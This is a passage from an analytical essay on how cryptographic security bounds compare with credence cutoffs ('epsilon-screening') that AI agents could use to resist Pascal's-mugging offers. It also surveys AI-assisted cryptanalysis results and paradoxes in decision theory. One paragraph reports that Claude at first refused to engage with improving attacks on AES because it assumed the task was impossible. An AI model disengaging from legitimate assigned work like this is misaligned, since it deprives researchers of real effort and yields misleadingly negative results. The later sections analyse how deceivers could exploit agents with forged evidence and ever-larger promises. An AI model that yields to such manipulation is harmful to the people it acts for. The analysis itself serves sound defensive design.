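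Strangers can also add to the list. Suppose 10,000 muggers each tell the agent a different story, and it gives each story a credence of 10^-15. The credences add up to 10^-11, ten times a budget of 10^-12. The probability that at least one story is true could be much smaller, since the stories might all depend on magic powers existing, but the agent would have to know how far they overlap. A QUIC receiver closes the connection when it runs out of budget. An agent could stop listening to strangers, but it would still have to deal with the possibilities it had already heard about or thought of itself.

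It is also unclear whose risks should share a budget. Kosonen points out in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give a different result from ignoring them for the population. Suppose an action exposes each of 8 billion people to an independent 10^-13 chance of death. With a cutoff of 10^-12, the risk to each person counts as zero, yet the chance that somebody dies is about 1 in 1,250. Similarly, a batch attack on AES keys may pose a negligible risk to each key's owner but not to the owners as a group. A company can decide to set one budget for all its customers' keys, but whether an agent should add up risks across people is partly an ethical question. A company that runs many copies of an agent would also have to decide whether the copies share one budget.

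Small probabilities also add up over a long enough run, which Pruss considers the biggest objection to ignoring them, though he thinks that trimming can answer it. Halving the budget every year would keep the total bounded but would also lower the agent's cutoff every year. Suppose an agent starts with a cutoff of 10^-12 and, as Pascal does, gives Bostrom's mugger a credence of 10^-16. It refuses the offer for the first 14 years, but in the fifteenth the cutoff falls to about 6 × 10^-17 and the agent hands over its wallet. When a cryptographer's share per event shrinks, a longer key or tag can make the event rarer to match, but lowering an agent's cutoff doesn't make the mugger's story any less believable.

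## When the stated probability is wrong

Even after a designer has counted every attempt and every target, a figure such as 2^-128 is still a conditional probability. It is the chance of a break if the key is random, the software works correctly, and no attack works much better than the known ones.

Nobody has proved the last of these for AES or any other cipher with short, reusable keys. Bernstein and Lange called it a conjecture that AES-128, 3,072-bit RSA keys and a standard 256-bit elliptic curve have a security level of 2^128. They thought the evidence supported the conjecture because attacks seemed to have more or less stopped improving.

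If a is the probability that at least one of the assumptions is false, then

chance of a break = (1 − a) × (chance if they all hold) + a × (chance if one fails).

The trillion-dollar attacker has a 2^-40 chance of finding a particular 128-bit key by search. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone finds a much better attack while the key is in use, and a 1-in-100 chance that such an attack would expose this key. The last term is then 1 in 100,000, about 11 million times larger than 2^-40. A 256-bit key would cut the chance of a successful search to 2^-168, but unless the longer key also hindered the new attack, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

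For the total probability of a break to be near 2^-128, the designer's probability that the assumptions are wrong must be about that small too. Someone that confident would expect to be wrong about once in 3 × 10^38 similar judgments. The history of cryptography doesn't support such confidence. While NIST was choosing its first quantum-resistant standards, researchers showed that several of the competing schemes were insecure. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one of them, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The same doubt applies to any tiny probability that an AI agent calculates from a model that might be wrong.

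### When an enemy picks the input

RSA needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and so does Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. Proving that such a number is prime is slow, so most software uses a faster test, usually Miller–Rabin, which has a small chance of error.

To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, with d odd, and picks a random number a, called the base. It then computes a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on, e numbers in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n. If n is prime, the first number is 1 or one of the numbers is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite (not prime). When n = 25, for example, the base 2 gives 8, 14 and 21, so 25 is composite. But the base 7 gives 18 and then 24, which is n − 1, so 25 passes the test with that base.

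For any odd composite number above 9, at most a quarter of the bases are misleading in this way. The chance that such a number passes t rounds with random bases is therefore at most (1/4)^t, which is 2^-80 for 40 rounds.

Most composites have far fewer misleading bases than that. If a program picks a 2,048-bit odd number at random and the number passes three rounds, the chance that it is composite is below about 2^-134 by a standard formula, compared with a worst-case bound of 1/64. Software that generates its own primes can therefore save time by running just a few rounds. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, took the number of rounds from a table that gave larger numbers fewer rounds and was designed to keep the error below 2^-80 for random inputs.

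In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues studied how primality tests handle numbers chosen by an attacker. They constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL's default test accepted as prime with probability 1/16, the worst case for two rounds. The advertised error rate was 2^-80, so the actual rate for these composites was 2^76 times higher.

The 2^-80 was correct as an average-case error, which is the chance that a randomly chosen number is composite given that it passed the test. It does not apply when an enemy chooses the number, because the enemy already knows that it is composite and cares about the chance that it will pass. That chance is the worst-case error, and it depends on the most misleading number anyone can construct, however rare such numbers are. ML-KEM's published failure rates are also average-case figures.

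In other libraries even the worst-case bound failed, because the bases weren't random. GNU GMP started its random number generator in the same state every time, so an attacker could predict which bases it would use. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed up to 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. Four other libraries picked their bases from a fixed list of primes, and for these they built composites that passed any number of rounds. The bound puts the probability of a composite passing 100 rounds at no more than 2^-200, but these composites passed with probability 1.

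If two people use Diffie–Hellman with a suitably chosen composite of this kind in place of a prime, someone who knows its factors can break the problem into small pieces, recover their key and read their messages. The messaging app Telegram, for example, gets its Diffie–Hellman numbers from a server, so a malicious server could do this to any users whose software doesn't check them properly. Even a 1/16 chance that the software accepts the composite is enough if it rejects bad numbers silently and lets the server try again.

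OpenSSL's users were safe from this attack. For Diffie–Hellman, OpenSSL requires both p and (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and Albrecht and colleagues couldn't construct a malicious p that passed both tests. They could for two libraries with looser requirements, Bouncy Castle and Botan, which both made changes in response.

A program can restore the 2^-80 guarantee by running 40 rounds with unpredictable bases. Albrecht and colleagues favour the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with a different kind of test. No known composite number passes it, but nobody has proved that none exists, so a library that uses it alone relies on a conjecture instead of a proved bound. Massimo and Paterson later designed a test, described in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, whose guarantee covers every input and which has no setting for the number of rounds.

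### When someone finds a better attack

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a scheme for digitally signing messages. HAWK, a candidate for a NIST standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The work cost about $100,000.

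HAWK is built on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but had left open whether anyone could find one. Mythos found one. The attack halves the effective key size, so HAWK would need keys twice as large for the same security. This would remove much of the reason for using HAWK, since its main attraction was its small size.

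A new attack cut the expected number of steps needed to find a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38. Before it was known, an attacker who stopped after 2^38 steps would have seemed to have a 2^-26 chance of success, or about 1 in 67 million, assuming that the chance grows in proportion to the number of steps. With the new attack, that many steps is enough to find the key. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack.

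Anthropic's other result that month, which was more limited, concerned a version of AES-128 weakened from 10 rounds to 7. Mythos made the best attack of one type 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits, mainly by removing the need to guess among 256 values. The attack still requires the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. TLS connections are supposed to change keys after about 2^34.5 blocks, about 2^70 times fewer. The attack also doesn't work on the full 10 rounds.

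In November, Anthropic announced a quantum attack on the family of lattices behind ML-KEM. Its running time is about n^(log n), where n measures the size of the lattice's components, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that at real key sizes the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, and far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-KEM. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speedup appears only when n is extremely large, whereas the standardised schemes fix n at 256, 512 or 1,024. The concrete security figures for ML-KEM therefore still hold for now, but the theory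 behind them looks weaker than it did. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon.

The RSA factoring records of September 2026 came from a drop in the effort required. Since 2020, the largest RSA number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. On September 3, Eric Lu factored one of 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Both used AI agents to adapt existing software to graphics cards and ran it on idle machines. Weis published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

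Neither record contradicted a published security level. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post on Lu's result, puts an 862-bit RSA key at about 74 bits of security, below the 80-bit level that NIST disallowed in 2014. RSA-2048, the size in common use, is still out of reach for ordinary computers. The surprise was that one person with an AI agent could break a record that had stood for six years.

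More serious news came in December, when *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public, but the companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

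According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The security levels people had assigned to these systems were therefore too high from the start. Even with the December findings, an attack may still take far too much computation to carry out. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a real system.

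### What failed attacks are worth

Nobody can prove that these problems are hard, so confidence in them comes mostly from failed attempts to solve them. *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (2026), an analysis by AI models under the cryptographer Matthew Green's direction, uses the published literature to estimate how much effort has gone into those attempts. It counts the papers each researcher wrote on breaking each kind of scheme and converts the counts into years of research.

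By this measure, lattices have received about 1.7 times as much effort as elliptic curves, and overtook them only in 2019. The ratio ranges from 1.3 to 2.6 depending on how one counts. The analysis may substantially overstate how much time researchers spent, and it covers only public work, not anything intelligence agencies have done in secret.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what a record of failure can support. Suppose that n years of research have produced no break, and that breaks come at some constant but unknown rate. The chance of at least one break in the next m years of research is then

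m/(n + m + 1).

Under this rule, after 1,000 years of research without a break, the chance of a break in the next year is about 0.1%. The chance would fall to 2^-128 only after about 2^128 years. The rule overstates the risk for a problem that has no better attack, but nobody knows which problems those are.

By the same formula, if AI systems did another 1,000 years' worth of research in one calendar year, the chance of a break in that year would be about 50% instead of 0.1%. HAWK's two years of review looked like decent evidence until a model overturned it with 60 hours of work. Schemes that survive the additional research will deserve more confidence than they have now, and researchers could reach that confidence in years rather than centuries.

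That only works if the AI systems really try. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, it wouldn't engage with the problem because it thought improving on them was impossible. In its first runs, it concluded that there was nothing easy to find. It found the seven-round attack after its researcher had told it several times to look for something new. Someone who had stopped after the first runs could have reported that an advanced model had attacked AES and failed.

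CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had already reported finding no better non-quantum attack on any of the main lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on the ones with less structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the less structured schemes, though its strength depends on how much effort went into the search.

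### When the analysis is mistaken

The stated probability can also be wrong because someone made a mistake working it out. In *CryptAttackTester*, Bernstein and Chou list errors in published estimates of how well attacks perform, and four of these errors are below. Subset-sum is the problem of finding which of n given numbers add up to a given total.

| Year | Published claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
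| 2010 | a subset-sum attack takes about 2^(0.3113n) steps | corrected to 2^(0.337n) in 2011 |
| 2017 | for a quantum attack that finds two inputs with the same n-bit hash, time multiplied by memory is about 2^(12n/25) | a calculation error; the right figure is 2^(13n/25) |
| 2019 | a subset-sum attack takes about 2^(0.255n) steps | withdrawn after three months because of a counting problem |
| 2019 | a quantum attack on certain lattices beats a standard method only from size 6,000 or so | corrected to about 2,000 in 2021, because of a sign error |

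All but the withdrawn paper had passed peer review at prominent venues. The 2017 error changed the conclusion. For a 256-bit hash, the claimed figure is about 2^123, but the corrected one is about 2^133, which is worse than the 2^128 already achieved by an attack without a quantum computer.

The first three mistakes made attacks look better than they were, so a designer who believed them would have been too cautious. The lattice estimate was more dangerous because it made the quantum attack look worse than it was. It had led to the "reassuring" conclusion that the attack would be useful only at very large sizes.

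Designers who try to avoid such errors by accepting only attacks with proved performance will usually overestimate security, because the best attacks usually rest on heuristics and experiments, and the proved ones are slower. The best running time proved in the 2010 subset-sum paper was about 2^(0.385n). At n = 256, a designer who relied on that figure would have overestimated the security by about 12 bits, even when measured against the corrected estimate for the faster attack.

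Bernstein and Chou's software requires a complete description of an attack, with formulas for the computation it takes and its probability of success, then runs the attack on small examples to check the formulas. For AES-128, they find that a simple key search takes a median of just under 2^141.89 bit operations. The exponent is above 128 because each trial takes tens of thousands of bit operations. NIST's estimate was 2^143, about twice as high. The disagreements are larger for McEliece, a 1978 encryption scheme, where earlier analyses left out overheads that increase the number of operations by a factor of roughly 2^10.

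Small tests catch miscalculations, but they can't rule out a better attack that nobody has thought of yet. Some attacks also take a long time to check. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack requires too much computation to run. Mythos found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

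An estimate with no mistakes in it can still be wrong if it rests on a false conjecture. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says, roughly, that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in 2026, and CIRG notes that the refutation has already led to slightly faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. For some figures, researchers can separate what they have proved from what they assume, as Barbosa and colleagues did for ML-KEM's failure rates.

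### Margins, reduced rounds and replacements

Cryptographers know that their assumptions might fail, and their simplest precaution is to leave a margin. If an attack turns out to be 2^20 times faster than expected, a key with 20 bits to spare is still long enough. A 256-bit cipher key would keep 128 bits of security even after an attack that halved its effective length, as the attack on HAWK did. But a longer key wouldn't have protected SIKE, and more rounds of primality testing don't help when the attacker can predict the bases.

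Ciphers like AES also have a margin in their number of rounds, which researchers measure by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The best attacks on AES-128 reach 7 of its 10 rounds, and decades of work have not extended them to all 10. An attack on 8 or 9 rounds would give users some warning before the full cipher was in danger.

The warning can be hard to interpret. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them took about 2^86 steps. Mythos found one that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic says this attack doesn't apply to all 24 rounds, but no formula converts the remaining 11 rounds into a probability that LEA will remain unbroken.

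Public-key schemes have no rounds to remove, so researchers test them by solving smaller instances. *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 2^35 times as much work as the largest public factoring record, and that breaking a common 256-bit elliptic curve would take about 2^69 times as much as the largest one publicly solved. Both estimates assume existing methods, and a single new method could eliminate these gaps.

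Another precaution is to combine two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 1% chance of failing over the next 20 years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The failures may not be independent, since an AI system good enough to break one scheme might well break the other. CIRG recommends such hybrids where possible, along with the highest security level each application can support.

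CIRG also recommends building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly. However, after the November lattice results, Ryan advised ML-KEM users to do nothing for the time being, because they were more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried change than through the new attack.

The replacement might also be weaker than the original. Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA responded to the AI discoveries by urging a faster move to quantum-resistant schemes, which are newer and, in his view, much less studied. The literature count suggests that lattices, at least, have had more scrutiny than elliptic curves, though the count is a rough measure and much of the scrutiny is recent.

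Replacing an algorithm works fairly well for signatures, because people can stop accepting the old kind. It works less well for secrets, because an attacker may already have copied the encrypted data. If the company that encrypted its records in 2018 switched to a new cipher in 2027, anyone who had already copied the records could still attack the old encryption, and the records have to stay secret until 2038.

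## Cutoffs on what an agent believes

The success bound δ limits how often attacks succeed, and the credence cutoff ε is the probability below which an agent ignores a possibility. Both are very small, but lowering δ makes a system safer, while lowering ε makes an agent more vulnerable to muggers. To lower δ, a designer has to lengthen a key or a tag, which makes attacks succeed less often. An agent with a lower ε acts on more claims, including more of the false ones that muggers invent.

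### One promise and two cutoffs

Suppose a mugger asks an agent for $5 and promises a vast reward in return. The agent's credence that the mugger will keep the promise is 10^-15, or about 2^-50. For simplicity, assume the agent values everything in dollars, with no upper limit.

If ε is 2^-40, or about 10^-12, the credence is below the cutoff, so the agent counts it as zero and values the offer at −$5 whatever the mugger promises. If ε is 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39, the credence is far above the cutoff and goes into the calculation. The mugger can then make the offer worth accepting by promising a reward worth more than 10^15 times the price, which for $5 is $5 quadrillion, because nothing limits the figure the mugger can name.

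In cryptography, 2^-128 is an excellent bound on the probability of a successful attack. A designer who copied it as a credence cutoff would instead let attacks in, because the agent would dismiss only promises it finds less likely than guessing a 128-bit key on the first attempt.

A very high ε doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes the agent ignore unlikely dangers. An agent with ε = 2^-10 would ignore nearly every mugger, but also a 1-in-2,000 chance that the medicine it is about to recommend is poisonous. This makes words like "strict" ambiguous when they describe ε. Razdan, for example, suggests "stricter thresholds in high-stakes settings". When a lot of money is at stake, that could mean a higher ε, to keep out fraudsters, or a lower one, to catch unlikely accidents.

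### From truncation to epsilon-screening

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) argued that rationality doesn't require anyone to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Smith was trying to solve the Pasadena game, a gamble whose expected utility is undefined, rather than Pascal's mugging. The resulting method, truncation, drops sufficiently unlikely outcomes and values the gamble by the rest.

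Bradley Monton went further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities attached to them. According to Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Monton requires the discounting that Smith only permits. The difference matters when designing an agent to resist muggers, because an agent merely permitted to ignore the mugger is also permitted to pay.

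Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16, would protect Bostrom's Pascal, who gives his mugger a credence of 10^-16. It wouldn't protect the agent above, whose credence is ten times higher. Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, within reason.

Older writers took their thresholds from risks that people ignore in everyday life. According to Kosonen, Buffon's 1 in 10,000 was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. The French mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risk of death for a man of 47 and a man of 37, reasoning that nobody worries about it. Both thresholds are based on how people treat small risks to themselves, so they don't measure how believable a liar can be.

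An attacker who can reverse one of an agent's choices with a big enough promise can reverse others the same way, and so rearrange the agent's preferences at will. Chalmers (2017), in *An offer you can't (rationally) refuse*, found that an agent with Smith's cutoff can't be exploited in this way.

Razdan turns the cutoff into epsilon-screening, a design rule under which an AI agent sets any probability below ε to zero before it compares its options. Razdan also recommends an optional cap on utility and a running estimate of how often offers are malicious. The agent can use this estimate to adjust ε.

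Razdan sets ε no lower than the probability that the agent's reasoning has failed, and gives 10^-10 as an example. The idea is that if a promise is less likely than a malfunction, a malfunction better explains any apparent evidence for it. A committee of agents that fail independently could use a lower cutoff, since a majority would rarely fail at the same time.

| Proposed cutoff | Value | A promise with credence 10^-15 |
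|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 10^-4 | ignored |
| Condorcet | 7 × 10^-6 | ignored |
| Razdan's example | 10^-10 | ignored |
| 2^-40 | 9 × 10^-13 | ignored |
| Monton | 5 × 10^-16 | counted |
| 2^-128 | 3 × 10^-39 | counted |

Smith's cutoff can vary from one decision to another. As Razdan describes it, the cutoff must never be higher than the probability of the gamble's most likely outcome, so that the agent can't ignore every outcome. A mugger could exploit this condition by adding a consolation prize worth a fraction of a cent, with the exact amount set by a random 60-bit number. Each possible amount has a probability of about 10^-18. The vast reward has a probability of 10^-15, which now makes it the most likely single outcome of paying, so the cutoff can't exclude it. Pruss's proposed trimming rule would still work, because it removes the most extreme values however finely the mugger divides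 the rest.

### Small risks and much smaller ones

Even when nobody manipulates how outcomes are described, a cutoff makes an agent ignore differences that ought to matter. Barrington imagines a clinician who has an absolute duty not to kill patients but ignores any risk below 1 in 500,000. Each dose of a vaccine has a 1-in-100-million chance of being defective and killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical makes the vaccine 100 times deadlier, raising the risk to 1 in a million. Both risks are below the cutoff, so the clinician sees no reason to prefer the original vaccine.

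A defender of cutoffs could move the threshold between the two risks, say to 1 in 50 million. The clinician would then reject the pink dose and use the original. But suppose a blue vaccine becomes available with a risk of 1 in a billion. To favour the blue dose over the original, the threshold has to drop below 1 in 100 million, so the original's risk now counts. Under the absolute duty, any risk that counts outweighs every benefit. The clinician therefore now prefers no vaccine to the original dose, a reversal caused only by the appearance of a third option.

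A better reply is to use small probabilities only to break ties. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a version called tail discounting. The agent sets aside a gamble's best and worst outcomes, up to a probability of ε at each end, and considers them only if the options are otherwise equal. The clinician would then choose the original over the pink. But any other difference between the options overrides the tie-breaker, so if the pink dose were one cent cheaper, the clinician would use it.

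Applying a cutoff also means ignoring how large a harm would be. In another of Barrington's cases, a driver's chance of hitting someone on the way to work is small enough to ignore. But if the car contained a device that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit a pedestrian, the driver should probably stay at home. Someone who treats the chance of a collision as zero would be equally willing to drive with or without the device.

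With a cutoff of ε = 10^-10, an agent would take into account a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, which is 10^-6 expected deaths. It would ignore a 10^-11 risk of killing all 8 billion people alive, which is 0.08 expected deaths, or 80,000 times as many. A designer can't simply remove this insensitivity to stakes, because it protects the agent from a mugger who keeps raising the stakes.

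An agent that counts a possibility as zero will also misjudge bets on it. Barrington describes someone who has promised not to play the trumpet while a housemate is home. The chance that the housemate is home tonight is 1 in 365, and the trumpeter ignores any probability below 1 in 350. A rich friend offers to pay the trumpeter $1 billion if the housemate is home, provided the trumpeter pays one cent if not. The trumpeter refuses this very favorable bet because they count the chance of winning as zero.

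Using one cutoff for playing and a lower one for betting doesn't help the trumpeter when a single choice involves both. Suppose the friend offers a gold trumpet that comes with the bet. The trumpeter can either count the possibility that the housemate is home, which brings both the billion dollars and the broken promise into the calculation, or ignore it, which leaves both out. Neither cutoff gives the sensible answer, which is to play the gold trumpet and take the bet.

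People can exploit this kind of mistake too. An agent with ε = 10^-6 would accept $1 to insure someone for $1 billion against an event with a probability of 10^-7, although the expected payout is $100. With ε = 10^-12, the agent would ignore a risk on such a policy only if the expected payout were no more than a tenth of a cent. A high cutoff therefore protects an agent from people who make incredible promises, but also lets people buy insurance from it for much less than the expected payout.

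### Long shots worth taking

An action can be worth taking even if it has little chance of success. Lewis gives the example of voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but a better government would benefit so many people that the vote can be worth thousands of dollars in expectation.

Kaczmarek compares two offers, each costing pocket change. In the first, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second. If the agent has about the same credence in both outcomes, no probability cutoff can rule out the first offer without also ruling out the second.

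Kaczmarek's solution is to ignore outlandish outcomes instead of improbable ones. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits our understanding of the weather, whereas a successful magic spell would force us to abandon our best understanding of the world.

In a first version of the rule, the agent ignores any outcome that departs too far from its model of the world. This fails when the agent is unsure which model is right. Suppose a home-made device would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. The disaster departs very far from the rival theory, so its average departure from the two theories could still be large enough for the agent to ignore it. Yet someone who thinks the two theories are equally likely obviously shouldn't switch the device on.

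Kaczmarek therefore counts an outcome as outlandish only if the agent's combined credence in the models where it happens is tiny. The designer still has to choose the size of a probability cutoff, which now applies to models rather than outcomes.

The rule makes it harder for a mugger to succeed by promising more. The mugger may begin with an ordinary story, but one person can deliver only so much in an ordinary world, and any larger promise has to involve something fantastic. A mugger can still succeed with a lie that stays below that limit. Kaczmarek acknowledges that the warlord might dump the medicine in the ocean whether or not it snows.

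### Timid and reckless agents

In a story told by Beckstead and Thomas, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years, and the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21.

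They prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** the theory is fanatical, so a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff can beat any sure one.
- **Timidity:** at some point, the theory refuses a slight reduction in the probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff would become.
- **Non-transitivity:** the theory ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

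A maximiser of unbounded expected utility is reckless, so muggings work on it. A cutoff makes the agent timid, but only once the odds are terrible. With ε = 10^-12, the agent would accept the first 27,617 trades and refuse the next one, whatever the devil offered. By then it would have exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance. With ε = 2^-128, it would accept all 50,000 trades and, if the devil kept offering them, about 38,700 more.

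Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no cutoff rules out exactly the objectionable long shots. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, an agent would still give up any finite good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of something sufficiently better, which seems hardly more reasonable than accepting slightly longer odds. They suggest a vague threshold might reduce the problem. That may help a theory of rationality, but a screening program has to accept or reject each offer.

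Tail discounting gives especially strange answers near the cutoff. If the chance of improving 10^80 lives is a trillionth of a percent below the cutoff, and the chance of improving one life is just above it, tail discounting treats the first chance as no better than the second.

A drawback of recklessness is that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. But Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people may dislike recklessness partly because they suspect a trick. They also suggest that reckless choices might be reasonable in unusual cases where the probabilities are clear, which would exclude the case of the stranger in an alley.

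A commenter on *Antipascaline agent*, a proposed AI design for resisting Pascal-type offers, raised a related objection. If an outcome with probability ε isn't worth giving up 1 unit of utility for, then its utility is less than 1/ε, so the designer might as well cap the utility function. The commenter thought the only reason to prefer the design was to allow intransitive preferences.

However, a cutoff can leave preferences transitive but violate Independence, the axiom that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, all else equal. Kosonen explains that combining gambles lowers the probabilities of their outcomes, which can push some below the cutoff.

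This leaves the agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that makes it pay for something it could have kept for free. Let ε be 10^-12, and suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a draw. Its ticket entitles it to one of two prizes:

- Prize A is 10 million units of utility for certain.
- Prize B is a one-in-10-million chance of 10^15 units, worth 100 million units in expectation.

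Before the draw, a ticket for prize B gives a 10^-13 chance of 10^15 units. The agent counts that chance as zero, so it will pay 1 unit to exchange a B ticket for an A ticket, which is worth 10 units. If it then wins the draw, the chance of prize B's payoff rises to 10^-7, which is above the cutoff. The agent now values B at ten times as much as A, so it pays another unit to switch back. Whether or not it wins the draw, it would have been better off keeping its original ticket.

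An agent that foresees the second trade could refuse the first, or commit to keeping prize A. Kosonen examines several such policies and still thinks money pumps may be one of the most serious problems for cutoffs.

The problem is awkward because cutoffs are supposed to prevent exploitation. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* discusses an argument that sophisticated AI systems will probably behave as if they maximise expected utility, since anything else would expose them to exploitative trades. But mugging an agent is easier than money-pumping it, because a mugger can succeed even when the agent is almost certain that the mugger is lying, while the money pump works only if the agent believes that the draw and the prizes are real.

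### Errors in tiny credences

A cutoff is only useful if the agent can tell which side of it a credence falls on. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell's (2022) continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a friend warns Pascal that very small mistakes may matter a great deal. If Pascal's credence had been 10^-19 instead of 10^-16, the promised 10^18 days would have been worth only a tenth of a day to him, less than his wallet.

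Pascal tries to plan for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10^-16 and half deserve 10^-20, but Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he estimates, the average credence they deserve is about 5 × 10^-17. Now suppose a mugger always offers him a 50% profit by Pascal's own estimate.

- If Pascal estimates 10^-16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. By the average credence, this is worth only 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse.
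- If Pascal estimates 10^-20, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days. By the average credence, this is worth more than 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept.

Pascal ends up planning to pay only the muggers who seem less trustworthy, which he admits is bizarre.

Errors can also raise the average estimate. Suppose the right credence is 10^-15 and Pascal is equally likely to arrive at 10^-16, 10^-15 or 10^-14. His average estimate is 3.7 × 10^-15, because the high error adds much more than the low one subtracts. Russell finds that allowing for mistakes changes how large an offer has to be, but that some offers are always large enough.

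A cutoff would block those offers if the agent's estimates stayed below it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 10^-15, the cutoff ε is 10^-12, and the exponent of the agent's estimate is normally distributed around -15 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will then overestimate by a factor of 1,000 or more, enough to reach the cutoff, about once in 740 times. If its errors on different stories are independent, a mugger who tries 1,000 stories has a 74% chance of getting at least one past the cutoff. If the standard deviation is 2, about one story in 15 will get through.

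These error rates are invented, but they show why epsilon-screening depends so much on the agent's estimates. Once the agent's credence in a false promise is above ε, it calculates like any other expected utility maximiser, and the mugger can name a reward large enough to persuade it.

### Is there room for a cutoff?

The cutoff ε has to be higher than any credence that a deceiver can get the agent to assign to a false promise, whether by telling a persuasive story, forging evidence or taking advantage of the agent's errors. If the best liar can raise that credence to 10^-9, a cutoff of 10^-12 offers no protection.

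The cutoff ε has to be lower than the probability of any risk the agent ought to heed. The precautions that Lewis describes would put the upper limit on ε at one in a million or below. The limit may need to be much lower for an AI agent that makes far more decisions than a person. If an agent makes a billion decisions a year, each with an independent 10^-11 chance of causing a disaster, it will cause one about once a century on average.

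Cooperation can lower the limit further. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. One will probably succeed if enough of them fire, but if every operator treats its own system's chance as zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

Razdan replies to such worries that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a realistic failure rate for an agent. For grave but very unlikely risks, engineers can use specialised safety analyses with different thresholds, outside the agent's everyday decisions. This is a reasonable answer for a nuclear plant, where people know in advance what to analyse, but it is less helpful when the agent is the first to learn of a danger, perhaps from a stranger. The agent can't exempt all warnings from the cutoff, because a mugger can threaten harm as well as promise rewards.

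For a cutoff to work, it has to satisfy

highest credence a deceiver can produce < ε < lowest probability of a real risk the agent must heed.

A suitable cutoff ε may not exist. If forged documents can raise an agent's credence in a false promise to 1 in 100,000, and the agent also has to heed one-in-a-million risks, any ε high enough to exclude the promise also excludes those risks. Anyone who proposes a cutoff for an agent therefore has to show that forged evidence can't raise its credence in a false promise as high as the probability of the least likely risk it must heed.

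## How small a failure rate can be shown for an AI agent

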